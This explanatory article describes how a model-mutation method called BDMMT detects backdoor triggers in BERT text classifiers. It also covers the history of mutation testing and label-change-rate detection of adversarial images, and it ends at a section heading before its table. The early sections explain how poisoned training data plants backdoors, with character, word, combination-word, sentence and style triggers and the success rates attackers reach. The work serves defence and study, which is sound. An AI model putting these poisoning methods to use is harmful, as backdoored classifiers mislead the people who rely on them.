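# Detecting Backdoor Triggers in Text Classifiers by Mutating the Model

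## Backdoors in text classifiers and the task of the detector

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label a film review as positive or negative, a comment as toxic or harmless, or a news story as sport or business. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the classifier assign any input containing a trigger to a target class that the attacker chose. The trigger may be a character, a word, a sentence or a writing style. On text without the trigger, the model performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to expose the backdoor.

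A defender can detect inputs that carry a trigger by altering the model instead of the text. The defender makes many copies of the model with small random changes (mutants), runs the same input through all of them, and measures how much the predicted probability changes. It tends to change less for inputs with a trigger. The idea came from software testing and was used in image recognition before *BDMMT* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to text classifiers based on the language model BERT.

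### From text to class probabilities

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that turns text into numbers. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. In the smaller version of the model, each token becomes a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position, and these lists then pass through 12 encoder layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list from the lists of all the tokens in the text, both before and after it, so by the last layer the numbers for "bank" depend on whether "river" or "loan" is nearby.

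A special marker sits in front of every input, and its final list of numbers, *C*, serves as a summary of the whole text. For classification, an output layer holds one row of weights *w* for each class, multiplies each row with *C* to get a score, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot C)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot C)}$$

A classifier might give a review probabilities of 0.93 for positive and 0.07 for negative, and then label it "positive". Most users look only at the label, but the probabilities are more sensitive because they can shift a good deal before the label changes.

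Training happens in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to fill in hidden words across about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, a user adds a small output layer and trains all the weights a little further on labelled examples of the task. Devlin and colleagues say that fine-tuning the pre-trained model takes an hour or less on one Google Cloud TPU for any result in their paper. People therefore often download a model that somebody else has trained, which gives an attacker the opportunity to supply one with a backdoor.

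### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces backdoor poisoning to BadNets, an attack on image classifiers that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to the target class. Text classifiers can be attacked in the same way. In *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024) give the example of an attacker who inserts the meaningless strings "cf" or "bb" into some of a sentiment classifier's training sentences and relabels them as negative. A model fine-tuned on this data will classify any sentence containing "cf" as negative, whatever the sentence means.

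Wei and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\min L(F_b) = \sum_i l(F_b(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j:\, y_j \neq c_t} l(F_b(x_j \oplus t), c_t)$$

Here *F<sub>b</sub>* is the backdoored model, *x* a text, *y* its correct class, *t* the trigger, *c<sub>t</sub>* the target class, and ⊕ the act of putting the trigger into the text. The function *l* measures the error on one example; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the desired class a low probability. The first sum is ordinary training, and it keeps the model accurate on clean samples. The second covers texts that do not belong to the target class, adds the trigger to each, and penalises the model unless it answers with the target class anyway. (Texts already in the target class would teach the model little about the trigger, since their content points to the same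 answer.)

The attack works so well because these two sums need not conflict. Liu and colleagues point out that triggers are often rare in natural text, and that large models have ample capacity to memorise rare patterns. If "cf" almost never occurs in the clean data, almost nothing there contradicts the planted rule.

The standard measure of how well the model has learned the backdoor rule is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. If an attacker adds the trigger to 1,000 negative reviews and the model classifies 970 of them as positive, the attack success rate is 97 per cent. Attackers also need clean accuracy, so *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts a backdoor attack as good only if both figures stay high.

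An attacker can backdoor a text classifier by poisoning a small share of its training data. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) reached an attack success rate of at least 97 per cent on toxic-comment detection after poisoning 3 per cent of the training data. They assumed a fairly weak attacker, who knows nothing about the model's architecture and can only plant text where a developer will collect it. A stronger attacker trains the model and uploads it to a public repository. "Clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker can alter training texts but not their labels, usually need more poisoned samples, according to NIST.

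### Four levels of trigger

Wei and colleagues sort text triggers into four levels. The table applies one of each to the same short review.

| Level | The review with a trigger | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Character | This moviе is great. | The last letter of "movie" is a Cyrillic е |
| Word | cf This movie is great. | A rare string stands in front |
| Sentence | I watched this 3D movie last weekend. This movie is great. | An extra sentence, always the same |
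| Style | Hark! This movie is most wondrous great. | The wording is mock-archaic |

A reader can't see the character trigger, but software can detect it because Latin e and Cyrillic е have different codes (U+0065 and U+0435) in Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters. Li and colleagues found that the replaced characters end up as BERT's "unknown" token, which gives the model a strong and consistent signal to link to the backdoor. However, a spelling checker will flag the replacements.

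The word and sentence triggers in the table are crude, and a person who read the training data would probably spot them. Later attacks are subtler. A word-level trigger can be a combination of common words. Wei and colleagues built one backdoor that is triggered by any natural sentence containing "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" together, where neither the individual words nor the sentence is suspicious. At the sentence level, Li and colleagues replaced the fixed text with a continuation that a language model writes for each input, so no two triggered texts share a sentence. The classifier learns to respond to the statistical patterns of machine-written prose that the triggered texts have in common.

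To use a style trigger, the attacker rewrites the whole text in the style of, for example, the Bible, Shakespeare or song lyrics, while roughly preserving its meaning. This leaves no inserted word for a defender to find and delete. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also lists triggers outside the four levels, which use sentence structure, punctuation, or cues spread over several turns of a conversation.

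### Where a defender can step in

Defences against backdoors depend on what the defender has access to. A defender with the training data can clean it before training begins. NIST describes methods that look for outliers, or for a separate cluster, in the model's internal representations of the training examples. These methods work better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data.

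A defender who has only the finished model can still check whether it contains a backdoor. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of data poisoning, calls this model inspection and places it before deployment. One approach trains a second classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their outputs on specially crafted inputs. Another searches for a pattern that reliably forces inputs into one class, because such a pattern is probably a trigger. This search is harder for text than for images because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to applying vision methods to text. It aims to determine whether a text encoder is backdoored without knowing the training data, the trigger, the target or the classifiers that will later use the encoder.

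BDMMT instead flags individual inputs at run time. It checks each text sent to the classifier for a trigger, without having to determine whether the model has a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) describes two ways a user can then handle a suspect input. The user can reject it, or remove the suspected trigger and run the classifier again. Run-time detectors differ in how much access to the model they need. Many alter only the text and need only the model's outputs, whereas mutating the model requires its weights.

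The detector is meant for someone who has downloaded a finished model. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) explains that users without enough data or computing power hand the training to someone else, or adopt a third party's data and models. A user who downloads a finished model never sees the training data, so she cannot clean it. She also does not know whether the model has a backdoor, or what kind of trigger would activate it. She may still have other clean text, such as the samples she collected to test the model, and BDMMT requires it. Further fine-tuning on clean text is not a reliable fix, since Wei and colleagues report that it has little effect on these backdoors.

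Zhou and colleagues doubt that defenders should focus on run-time filtering. They argue that users cannot realistically be expected to know that a backdoor exists, so the model's provider should build in the protection. This is sensible advice when the provider is honest and merely had bad data, but it doesn't help in the case Wei and colleagues describe, where the attacker supplies the model. Their doubt is still partly justified, because a run-time detector has to examine every input for as long as the model is in service, and every alarm it raises on a clean model is false.

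### Measuring a detector

Two rates describe a detector at a given setting. The detection rate is the share of backdoor samples that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Some researchers, including Liu and colleagues, use the terms false acceptance rate, which is the share of backdoor samples that the detector misses (one minus the detection rate), and false rejection rate, which is the same as the false positive rate.

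Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Researchers therefore add combined scores. The F1 score brings in precision, the share of alarms that are real:

$$F_1 = 2 \times \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and it is high only if both ingredients are high.

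Most detectors give each sample a score and leave the user to pick a threshold. A lower threshold catches more triggers but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoor sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. BDMMT's published AUC values match a simpler formula, (detection rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2, which is the area under straight lines joining the point for a single threshold to the corners of the plot. These values therefore add no information to the two rates printed beside them and do not show how the detector would perform at a stricter threshold.

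An alarm's usefulness also depends on how common triggers are. Wei and colleagues report a detection rate of 89.37 per cent and a false positive rate of 4.25 per cent against word-level triggers in film reviews from the IMDB website. Suppose the detector screens 100,000 texts sent to a classifier, and one in 1,000 carries a trigger. (This proportion is an assumption; nobody has a good figure for real traffic.) The detector flags about 89 of the 100 triggered texts and about 4,246 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 2 per cent of its roughly 4,335 alarms are real.

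The F1 score for the same experiment is high, at 0.903, because triggers were common in the test set. The published figures imply that about one text in three carried a trigger, so roughly 91 per cent of alarms were real. If only one text in 1,000 carried a trigger, the same detector at the same setting would have an F1 score of about 0.04.

Whether it is tolerable for only 2 per cent of alarms to be real depends on what happens after an alarm. If the text goes to a human moderator, the moderator has to check about 43 of every 1,000 texts received. If the text is blocked, about one in 24 ordinary users is blocked by mistake. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent, nearly fifty times lower than the reported rate, for even half of the alarms to be real at this detection rate.

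## 1971 to 2019: mutation testing moves from programs to neural networks

The mutants in BDMMT come from mutation testing, a technique for checking the tests of ordinary computer programs. When a program passes all its tests, either the program is sound or the tests are too weak to find its faults. To help tell which, the tester puts small faults into copies of the program and counts how many the tests detect.

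Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing in 1971, in a class term paper titled "Fault Diagnosis of Computer Programs". Offutt and Untch write in *Mutation 2000* that major work on it appeared only at the end of the 1970s. Researchers generally cite *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) as the founding paper.

### Killing a mutant

Suppose a shop gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more and counts orders in whole pounds. Its program checks the condition `total >= 50`. A mutation operator is a rule for altering the code, such as "replace one comparison sign with another" or "change a constant by one". The table shows the results of the original condition and three mutants for two test orders.

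| Condition | Order of £80 | Order of £50 |
|---|---|---|
| `total >= 50` (original) | free | free |
| `total > 50` | free | not free |
| `total <= 50` | not free | free |
| `total > 49` | free | free |

A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's. The £80 order kills `total <= 50` but not `total > 50`, because 80 satisfies both that condition and the original `total >= 50`. A tester with only this test would miss the common mistake of writing `>` for `>=`. The £50 order kills that mutant because the two conditions give different results only when the total is exactly 50.

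No test can kill `total > 49`, which means the same as the original when orders are whole pounds. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the count:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

The £80 order alone scores 1/2, and the two orders together score 1. Equivalent mutants are easy to spot in one line of code, but no program can find all of them automatically, because program equivalence is undecidable (Jia and Harman, *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*). People usually have to inspect some of the surviving mutants by hand.

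### Why small faults might be enough

A tester cannot plant every possible fault, so mutation testing plants only tiny ones. This makes sense if programmers are competent, meaning that even their faulty programs are nearly right. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of a good test set in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. The set must be finite, and if a program written by a competent programmer who understood the task handles every input in the set correctly, then it must be correct on all inputs.

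For complicated faults, mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the claim by DeMillo and colleagues that tests which uncover simple errors also tend to uncover much more complex ones. Jia and Harman describe experiments in which Offutt took test data that killed mutants with a single change and found that it also killed over 99 per cent of mutants with two or three changes. This is good evidence about combinations of planted faults, but it doesn't show that real faults behave the same way. Later work at Google offers encouraging evidence about real faults, since tests generated to kill mutants also caught bugs in production systems.

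### From code to weights

The operators and assumptions do not carry over easily to neural networks. A network's rules are learned in training and stored as weights rather than written by a programmer, so the same code can define a BERT classifier that sorts film reviews and one that sorts news stories. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) also note in *DeepMutation* that even a slight change to a training program can make it crash or produce an obviously poor model. Any test would kill such a mutant, so it doesn't help the tester judge how good the tests are.

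Two groups proposed mutation operators for neural networks in 2018. MuNN, by Shen and colleagues, has five, which delete or replace parts of a trained network such as neurons, weights and activation functions. DeepMutation has sixteen, of which eight change the training data or training program and eight change the trained model directly.

DeepMutation's source-level operators change the training data or the training program, so the tester has to train a new model for every mutant. Five of them alter the data by duplicating, mislabelling, deleting or reordering examples, or by adding noise. The other three alter the program by removing a layer, adding a layer or removing activation functions. Model-level operators edit the trained network directly and need no training. Ma and colleagues compare this to altering a program's compiled code instead of its source.

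In 2019 DeepMutation++ added nine operators for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, count seventeen operators in this tool, all model-level. They also cite two comparisons in which mutating the trained model was about 61 and 150 times faster than mutating before training.

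Someone who has downloaded only a finished classifier cannot use the source-level operators, because those need the training data and the training program.

### The eight model-level operators

A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. DeepMutation's model-level operators change different parts of this calculation.

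| Operator | Acts on | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | Single weights | Replaces a weight *w* with a random value from a normal distribution centred on *w*. The tester sets the standard deviation σ, and 99.7 per cent of new values fall within 3σ of *w* |
| Weight shuffling | A neuron | Reorders the weights on the neuron's incoming connections |
| Neuron effect block | A neuron | Sets the weights on its outgoing connections to zero, so that later layers receive nothing from it |
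| Neuron activation inverse | A neuron | Reverses the sign of the neuron's sum before the activation function |
| Neuron switch | Two neurons in a layer | Swaps them, so that each takes over the other's influence on the next layer |
| Layer deactivation | A layer | Removes the layer's effect, as if someone had deleted it |
| Layer addition | The network | Inserts an extra layer, which may be a copy of an existing one |
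| Activation function removal | A layer | Removes the activation function from the whole layer |

Layer deactivation and layer addition work only where a layer's output has the same shape as its input, because otherwise the next layer would not fit. BERT's encoder layers meet this condition, since each takes in and gives out 768 numbers per token. DeepMutation++ has a slightly different set of operators for ordinary networks. Ahmed and colleagues' list of them includes layer duplication as a separate operator but not activation function removal.

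Changing one weight in a network of realistic size would usually have no visible effect, so Ma and colleagues had the weight and neuron operators change a random 1 per cent of the weights or neurons in each mutant. This percentage is called the mutation rate.

### Two mutants of a tiny network

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the effect. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> be two numbers that describe a review, and let the network compute

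$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2)$$

$$s = h_1 - h_2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the review is positive, and the network labels the review positive if *p* is above 0.5. With two classes, the formula for BERT's output layer reduces to this one, with *s* as the difference between the two scores.

Weight shuffling on the first neuron swaps its incoming weights, so *h*<sub>1</sub> becomes max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub>). A neuron effect block on the second neuron sets its outgoing weight to zero, so *s* equals *h*<sub>1</sub>. The table covers two reviews, A with inputs (3, 2) and B with inputs (1, 0).

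| Model | A: *s* | A: *p* | B: *s* | B: *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 − 5.5 = 2.5 | 0.924 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.622 |
| First neuron's weights shuffled | 7 − 5.5 = 1.5 | 0.818 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0.378 |
| Second neuron blocked | 8 | 0.9997 | 2 | 0.881 |

If both reviews really are positive, only B kills the shuffled mutant. Neither review kills the blocked mutant, although B's probability rises by 0.26.

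Confident predictions look stable because the curve that turns scores into probabilities is steepest at a probability of 0.5 and almost flat near 0 and 1. In this example, shuffling lowers both scores by 1, but A's probability falls by 0.11 and B's by 0.24. Blocking raises A's score by 5.5 and B's by only 1.5, yet B's probability still changes more. When an input's probability is close to 1, a large change inside the network can therefore have little visible effect, whatever made the model so confident.

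### How DeepMutation scores a test set

The classical mutation score works badly for neural networks. A test set for an image classifier may contain thousands of images, and almost any mutant will probably misclassify at least one of them, so nearly every test set would score close to 1.

Ma and colleagues count classes instead. They first discard the test inputs that the original model gets wrong. An input then kills class *c* of a mutant if the original correctly puts it in *c* and the mutant puts it somewhere else. If there are *n* mutants and *q* classes, and the test set kills *k*<sub>i</sub> classes of mutant *i*, the score is

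$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_n}{n \times q}$$

Suppose there are ten classes and two mutants, and the test set kills seven classes of one mutant and four of the other. The score is 11/20, or 0.55. A score of 1 would require every mutant to fail on at least one test input from every class. Ma and colleagues also report the average error rate, which is the share of test inputs that a mutant gets wrong, averaged over all mutants. They discard any mutant with an error rate above 20 per cent because it differs too much from the original.

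They tried this on two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects such as cars and cats). Two of their networks read digits, with 97.0 and 98.7 per cent accuracy on test data, and the third classified the CIFAR-10 images with 78.3 per cent accuracy. For each network they compared a test set drawn evenly from all classes, which should be the better test, with one in which each image had an 80 per cent chance of coming from one particular class.

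The evenly sampled set scored higher in every comparison. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since a score that counts classes tends to favour a set that covers them evenly. The average error rate, which doesn't count classes, was also higher for the even set, but sometimes only slightly. With model-level mutants and 1,000 test images, it was 4.38 per cent against 4.06 per cent on the smaller digit network, and 11.48 against 9.00 per cent on the CIFAR-10 network. Larger sets did not always produce higher error rates. On the CIFAR-10 network, 1,000 test images produced higher rates than 5,000 training images drawn in the same way.

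Ma and colleagues also scored each class separately. On the smaller digit network, images of 3 scored lowest, with a mutation score of 6.25 per cent out of a possible 10 per cent and an average error rate of 1.48 per cent, compared with 9.72 and 10.45 per cent for images of 8. Ma and colleagues conclude that the test set needs better images of 3. However, the low scores could also mean that this network recognises 3s very robustly, in which case they reflect the model and its inputs more than the quality of the tests.

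Ma and colleagues' explanation of their method fits both readings. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class, and the border between regions is the decision boundary. A mutation shifts the boundary a little. Inputs close to the boundary cross it and kill the mutant, just as the £50 order did, while inputs far from it keep their label. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram of a two-class model, but they did not measure how far inputs were from the boundary in their experiments.

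### Is it still mutation testing?

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, doubt that much of this work counts as mutation testing, which changes the program but not the tests. In their view, training data serves as a test suite, because training revises the model until it gives the right answer on enough of the examples. An operator that falsifies training labels therefore changes the tests, not the program. Only model-level operators clearly fit the classical pattern.

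They find that even these operators do not fit the assumptions from the 1970s well. A training algorithm takes the programmer's place in writing the weights, and no training algorithm accidentally duplicates a layer or changes an activation function halfway through. It is also unclear what "nearly correct" means for a model, since a perfect fit to the training data is a sign of overfitting. The coupling effect depends on a distinction between simple and complex faults, and networks have no obvious equivalent. Neurons differ greatly in importance, so changing one may have no effect or a large one. Even without mutation, training the same model twice on the same data can produce quite different weights.

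Jahangirova and Tonella had already dealt with this last difficulty in 2020 by changing the definition of killing a mutant. *DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The tester trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and measures the accuracy of all 40 models on the test set. The test set kills the mutant only if the two groups of accuracies differ significantly (*p* < 0.05) and the difference is not negligible in size, so a chance drop in one training run no longer counts.

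DeepCrime, a tool from 2021, uses this criterion and also addresses the complaint about realism. Its operators imitate real mistakes, such as wrong labels, a badly chosen learning rate or the wrong loss function. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) traces DeepCrime's 24 operators to 793 real faults. The tool also searches for the smallest mutation that the tests can detect. For instance, it may start by deleting 99 per cent of the training data. If the tests detect this, it tries 49.5 per cent, and it keeps halving the range until it finds the limit. Riccio and colleagues give an example in which the training data detects deletions of 10 per cent or more, while the test set detects only those of 25 per cent or more. The test set's score for this operator is the ratio of the two detected ranges, 0.74/0.89, or 0.83.

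Ahmed and colleagues checked whether such mutants really do behave more like real faults. They gathered 86 real faults from public collections, each paired with a corrected version, and mutated the corrected version with both DeepCrime and DeepMutation++. They trained each model five times. For every test input *t* they then computed *K*(*t*), the share of runs in which the original was right and the altered model wrong. The coupling strength between a mutant *M* and a real fault *F* is

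$$CS(M, F) = \frac{\sum_t \min(K_M(t),\, K_F(t))}{\sum_t K_M(t)}$$

A mutant's coupling to a real fault equals 1 if every input that exposes the mutant exposes the fault at least as often. DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults, though Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in DeepCrime's favor. DeepCrime's best operators reached a median of about 0.60. The best model-level operator, neuron effect block, reached about 0.50, and the operators that change whole layers came last.

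These results show a conflict between Panichella and Liem's two complaints. The model-level operators, which they accept as genuine mutation, produce less realistic mutants than DeepCrime, which includes operators on training data that they do not accept. The difference in realism is also modest. On a stricter measure, which also penalises a mutant for missing inputs that expose the real fault, DeepCrime's operators had medians between about 0.15 and 0.25, and the model-level operators had medians below 0.20. Mutants of either kind mostly fail on different inputs from the faults they represent. DeepCrime also makes only one kind of change per mutant, whereas real faults often combine several.

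### The cost of many mutants

Mutation testing requires a lot of computation, which has held it back from the start. Offutt and Untch describe Mothra, a system for Fortran programs with 22 mutation operators, and report that five of these gave almost the same coverage as the full set. Using only those five reduced the computation at least fourfold for small programs and up to fiftyfold for larger ones. Running a random 10 per cent of the mutants was only 16 per cent less effective than running them all. Another method draws mutants at random and stops once it has enough evidence for a statistical decision, so the number of mutants varies from case to case.

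In *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, Lyons and Ghanbari (2025) tested two ways to speed up mutation testing of neural networks. Neuron clustering groups neurons with similar weights and mutates each group together, which produces fewer mutants. Mutant clustering generates all the mutants, groups those with similar changes in similar places, then runs one from each group and uses its result for the whole group. Lyons and Ghanbari compared both methods with exhaustive testing on eight small image classifiers.

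| Method | Average cut in testing time | Average error in mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron clustering | 69.77% | −26.84% (score too high) |
| Mutant clustering | 35.31% | 1.96% |

Neuron clustering saves more time but distorts the score, because mutating several neurons at once is a bigger change than mutating one. The error for mutant clustering is small partly because it is an average. With large clusters, the randomly chosen representative sometimes made the score too high and sometimes too low, and these errors cancelled out. Both time savings are averages over ten settings, from hardly any clustering to a great deal, so they do not describe a setting that anyone would choose.

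The largest of these classifiers has about 480,000 weights, while the smaller version of BERT has about 110 million. Lyons and Ghanbari say that their methods still need testing on transformers such as BERT. Researchers also have not settled which mutation operators to use, and *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) returns to the old idea of keeping only the best ones.

A run-time detector that uses mutants also needs extra computation. The defender makes the mutants once, but with 100 of them, each incoming text needs 101 classifications instead of one.

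### From grading a test set to judging one input

Lyons and Ghanbari list many uses of mutated networks beyond grading tests, including finding faults, repairing models, choosing which data to label first and detecting adversarial samples. Grading tests and detecting adversarial samples can use the same grid, with one row for each input, one column for each mutant and a mark in every cell where the mutant's label differs from the original model's. Ma and colleagues condense the whole grid into one score for the test set, while a detector uses only the row for the input it is checking. Researchers later named the share of marked cells in that row the label change rate.

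Reading the grid this way removes the need for correct labels. Ma and colleagues count only inputs that the original model classifies correctly, so they need labelled data. A detector compares each mutant's output with the original model's, whether or not the original is correct, so it can check new, unlabelled text. The mutants also no longer have to resemble human mistakes, so much of Panichella and Liem's criticism no longer applies. However, the detector works only if the inputs it is meant to find respond to mutation differently from ordinary ones, a condition that software testers never had to check.

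## 2018 to 2019: adversarial images and the label change rate

An attacker can fool an image classifier without planting a backdoor. He slightly changes the pixels of an ordinary picture so that it looks the same to a person but the classifier mislabels it. In 2018, researchers in Singapore and at Zhejiang University in China noticed that a small random disturbance changes the label of these adversarial samples far more often than the label of a normal picture. They measured this first by disturbing the picture and later by mutating the model.

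### Disturbing the picture

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (May 2018), Wang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 altered copies of each picture, for example by changing the lighting or covering a small rectangle. They then measured the share of copies that the classifier labelled differently from the original. On the MNIST digits, with the smallest disturbance, this share averaged 0.13 per cent for normal pictures and 10.41 per cent for adversarial samples from C&W, an attack that searches for the smallest change that will fool the model.

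They explained the difference by saying that misclassified points are rare in the space around any picture, so a random step away from one will usually reach a correctly classified point, while the reverse seldom happens. This can't fully explain the results on MNIST, where about 90 per cent of the disturbed C&W copies kept their wrong label. If misclassified points were that rare, nearly all of those copies should have returned to the correct label.

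The method needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works on a model whose weights are secret. It raised false alarms on about 3 per cent of normal MNIST images and 2 per cent of normal CIFAR-10 images. But it missed many attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it caught only about 56 per cent of C&W samples.

### Disturbing the model

In December the group kept the picture fixed and altered the classifier. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, presented this version at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2019. For an input *x*, an original model *f* and a set of mutants *F*, they define the label change rate as

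$$\varsigma(x) = \frac{\text{number of mutants } f_i \text{ in } F \text{ with } f_i(x) \neq f(x)}{\text{number of mutants in } F}$$

If 21 of 500 mutants give a picture a different label from the original model, its label change rate is 4.2 per cent.

They made the mutants with four of DeepMutation's model-level operators: Gaussian fuzzing, weight shuffling, neuron switch and neuron activation inverse. They kept a mutant only if its accuracy on test data was at least 90 per cent of the original model's, because a badly damaged mutant would relabel normal and adversarial images alike and so be little help in telling them apart. The rule still allows a fair amount of damage. The original digit classifier was right on 98.3 per cent of test images, so a mutant could pass with about 88.5 per cent. The rule requires labelled test data but not the training data.

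The experiments used LeNet (236 neurons) on MNIST and GoogLeNet (7,914 neurons) on CIFAR-10. For each operator and mutation rate, Wang and colleagues generated 500 mutants that passed the accuracy rule. The table gives average label change rates for the activation inverse operator, at a mutation rate of 0.05 on MNIST (12 neurons per mutant) and 0.005 on CIFAR-10 (40 neurons per mutant).

| Kind of image | How it arises | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
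|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Unaltered, and the model labels it correctly | 3.88% | 5.05% |
| Misclassified | Unaltered, but the model gets it wrong | 32.53% | 32.18% |
| FGSM | The attacker shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the model's error | 54.54% | 27.87% |
| JSMA | The attacker changes a few influential pixels | 59.07% | 47.75% |
| C&W | The attacker searches for the smallest change that works | 27.73% | 33.95% |
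| DeepFool | The attacker looks for the shortest way across the decision boundary | 50.30% | 47.70% |
| Black-box | The attacker fools a substitute model trained to imitate the target | 53.97% | 21.66% |

Adversarial images from every attack had a much higher label change rate than normal images. Raising the mutation rate increased the label change rate for all images but narrowed the relative difference. On MNIST, the label change rate for FGSM images was 37 times that for normal images at a mutation rate of 0.01, and 14 times at 0.05.

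### The boundary hypothesis

Wang and colleagues now explained the effect by how close adversarial images lie to the decision boundary. Most attacks are designed to change the image as little as possible, so they stop soon after it crosses the boundary into the wrong class. The resulting images are therefore among the first to change label when a mutation shifts the boundary.

This effect could be strong, as a simple model shows. Suppose each mutation adds a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1, to the gap between the scores of the top two classes. An image with a gap of 0.1 would change label in about 46 per cent of mutants, and one with a gap of 2 in about 2 per cent. An image exactly on the boundary would change label in half of them, close to the MNIST rates for four of the five attacks.

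The exception is C&W, which is designed to make smaller changes than FGSM. Its images should therefore lie closer to the boundary, yet on MNIST their label change rate is only half that of FGSM images. On CIFAR-10 the C&W images have the higher rate. Wang and colleagues did not measure any image's distance from the boundary, so their results are compatible with the hypothesis but do not test it directly.

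### The sequential test

Wang and colleagues used the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It checks the evidence after each mutant and stops once there is enough to decide. For clear cases, this takes less computation than running the image through all 500 mutants and comparing its label change rate with a threshold.

The defender first chooses a threshold *h* for the label change rate and a half-width δ. The test then compares two possible rates, *p*<sub>0</sub> = *h* + δ, which would be suspicious, and *p*<sub>1</sub> = *h* − δ, which would be normal. If *z* of the first *n* mutants have changed the label, the ratio is

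$$R = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z} \times \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z}$$

This is the probability of the observed results at the normal rate divided by their probability at the suspicious rate. The detector uses it as follows:

1. Start with *R* = 1 and run the image through one mutant.
2. If the label changes, multiply *R* by *p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>0</sub>, which is less than 1. If it stays the same, multiply *R* by (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>), which is slightly more than 1.
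3. Flag the image if *R* has fallen to β/(1 − α) or below. Clear it if *R* has risen to (1 − β)/α or above. Otherwise go on to the next mutant.

Here α and β are the error probabilities the defender will accept. Wang and colleagues set both to 0.05, so the detector flags an image at *R* = 1/19 and clears it at *R* = 19.

Their settings for MNIST, with activation inverse at a mutation rate of 0.05, are enough to calculate an example, though they do not give one. The average label change rate for normal images was 3.88 per cent, with a 99 per cent confidence interval of ±0.53 points. They took the top of this interval, 4.41 per cent, as the threshold and a tenth of the threshold, 0.441 points, as the half-width. This gives *p*<sub>0</sub> = 4.851 per cent and *p*<sub>1</sub> = 3.969 per cent. Each label change multiplies *R* by 0.818, and each unchanged label multiplies it by 1.0093.

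- **To flag an image:** 0.818<sup>14</sup> is 0.060 and 0.818<sup>15</sup> is 0.049. The limit is 0.053, so 15 label changes in a row are enough.
- **To clear an image:** 1.0093 must be multiplied by itself about 320 times to reach 19, so the image needs about 320 unchanged labels in a row.

The difference is so large because most mutants leave the label alone in either case, so one unchanged label is weak evidence. A single label change cancels out about 22 unchanged ones. An image with the average FGSM rate would need roughly 30 mutants by the same arithmetic, and one with the average C&W rate roughly 60. (The figure of 320 assumes the standard test, which updates *R* after every mutant. The published pseudocode updates it only after a label change, and would never clear an image whose label never changed.)

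The error bounds limit the chance that the test puts an image's label change rate on the wrong side of the threshold, provided that the rate lies outside the narrow band around it. If a normal image has a rate of 10 per cent, the test correctly puts it above the threshold but wrongly flags it as adversarial. The bounds do not limit how often this happens.

### Detection and false alarms

The table shows results with the same mutation rates as before. The detection figures are averages over the attacks and the misclassified images, but the CIFAR-10 figures omit the black-box attack. False alarms are normal images that the detector flagged.

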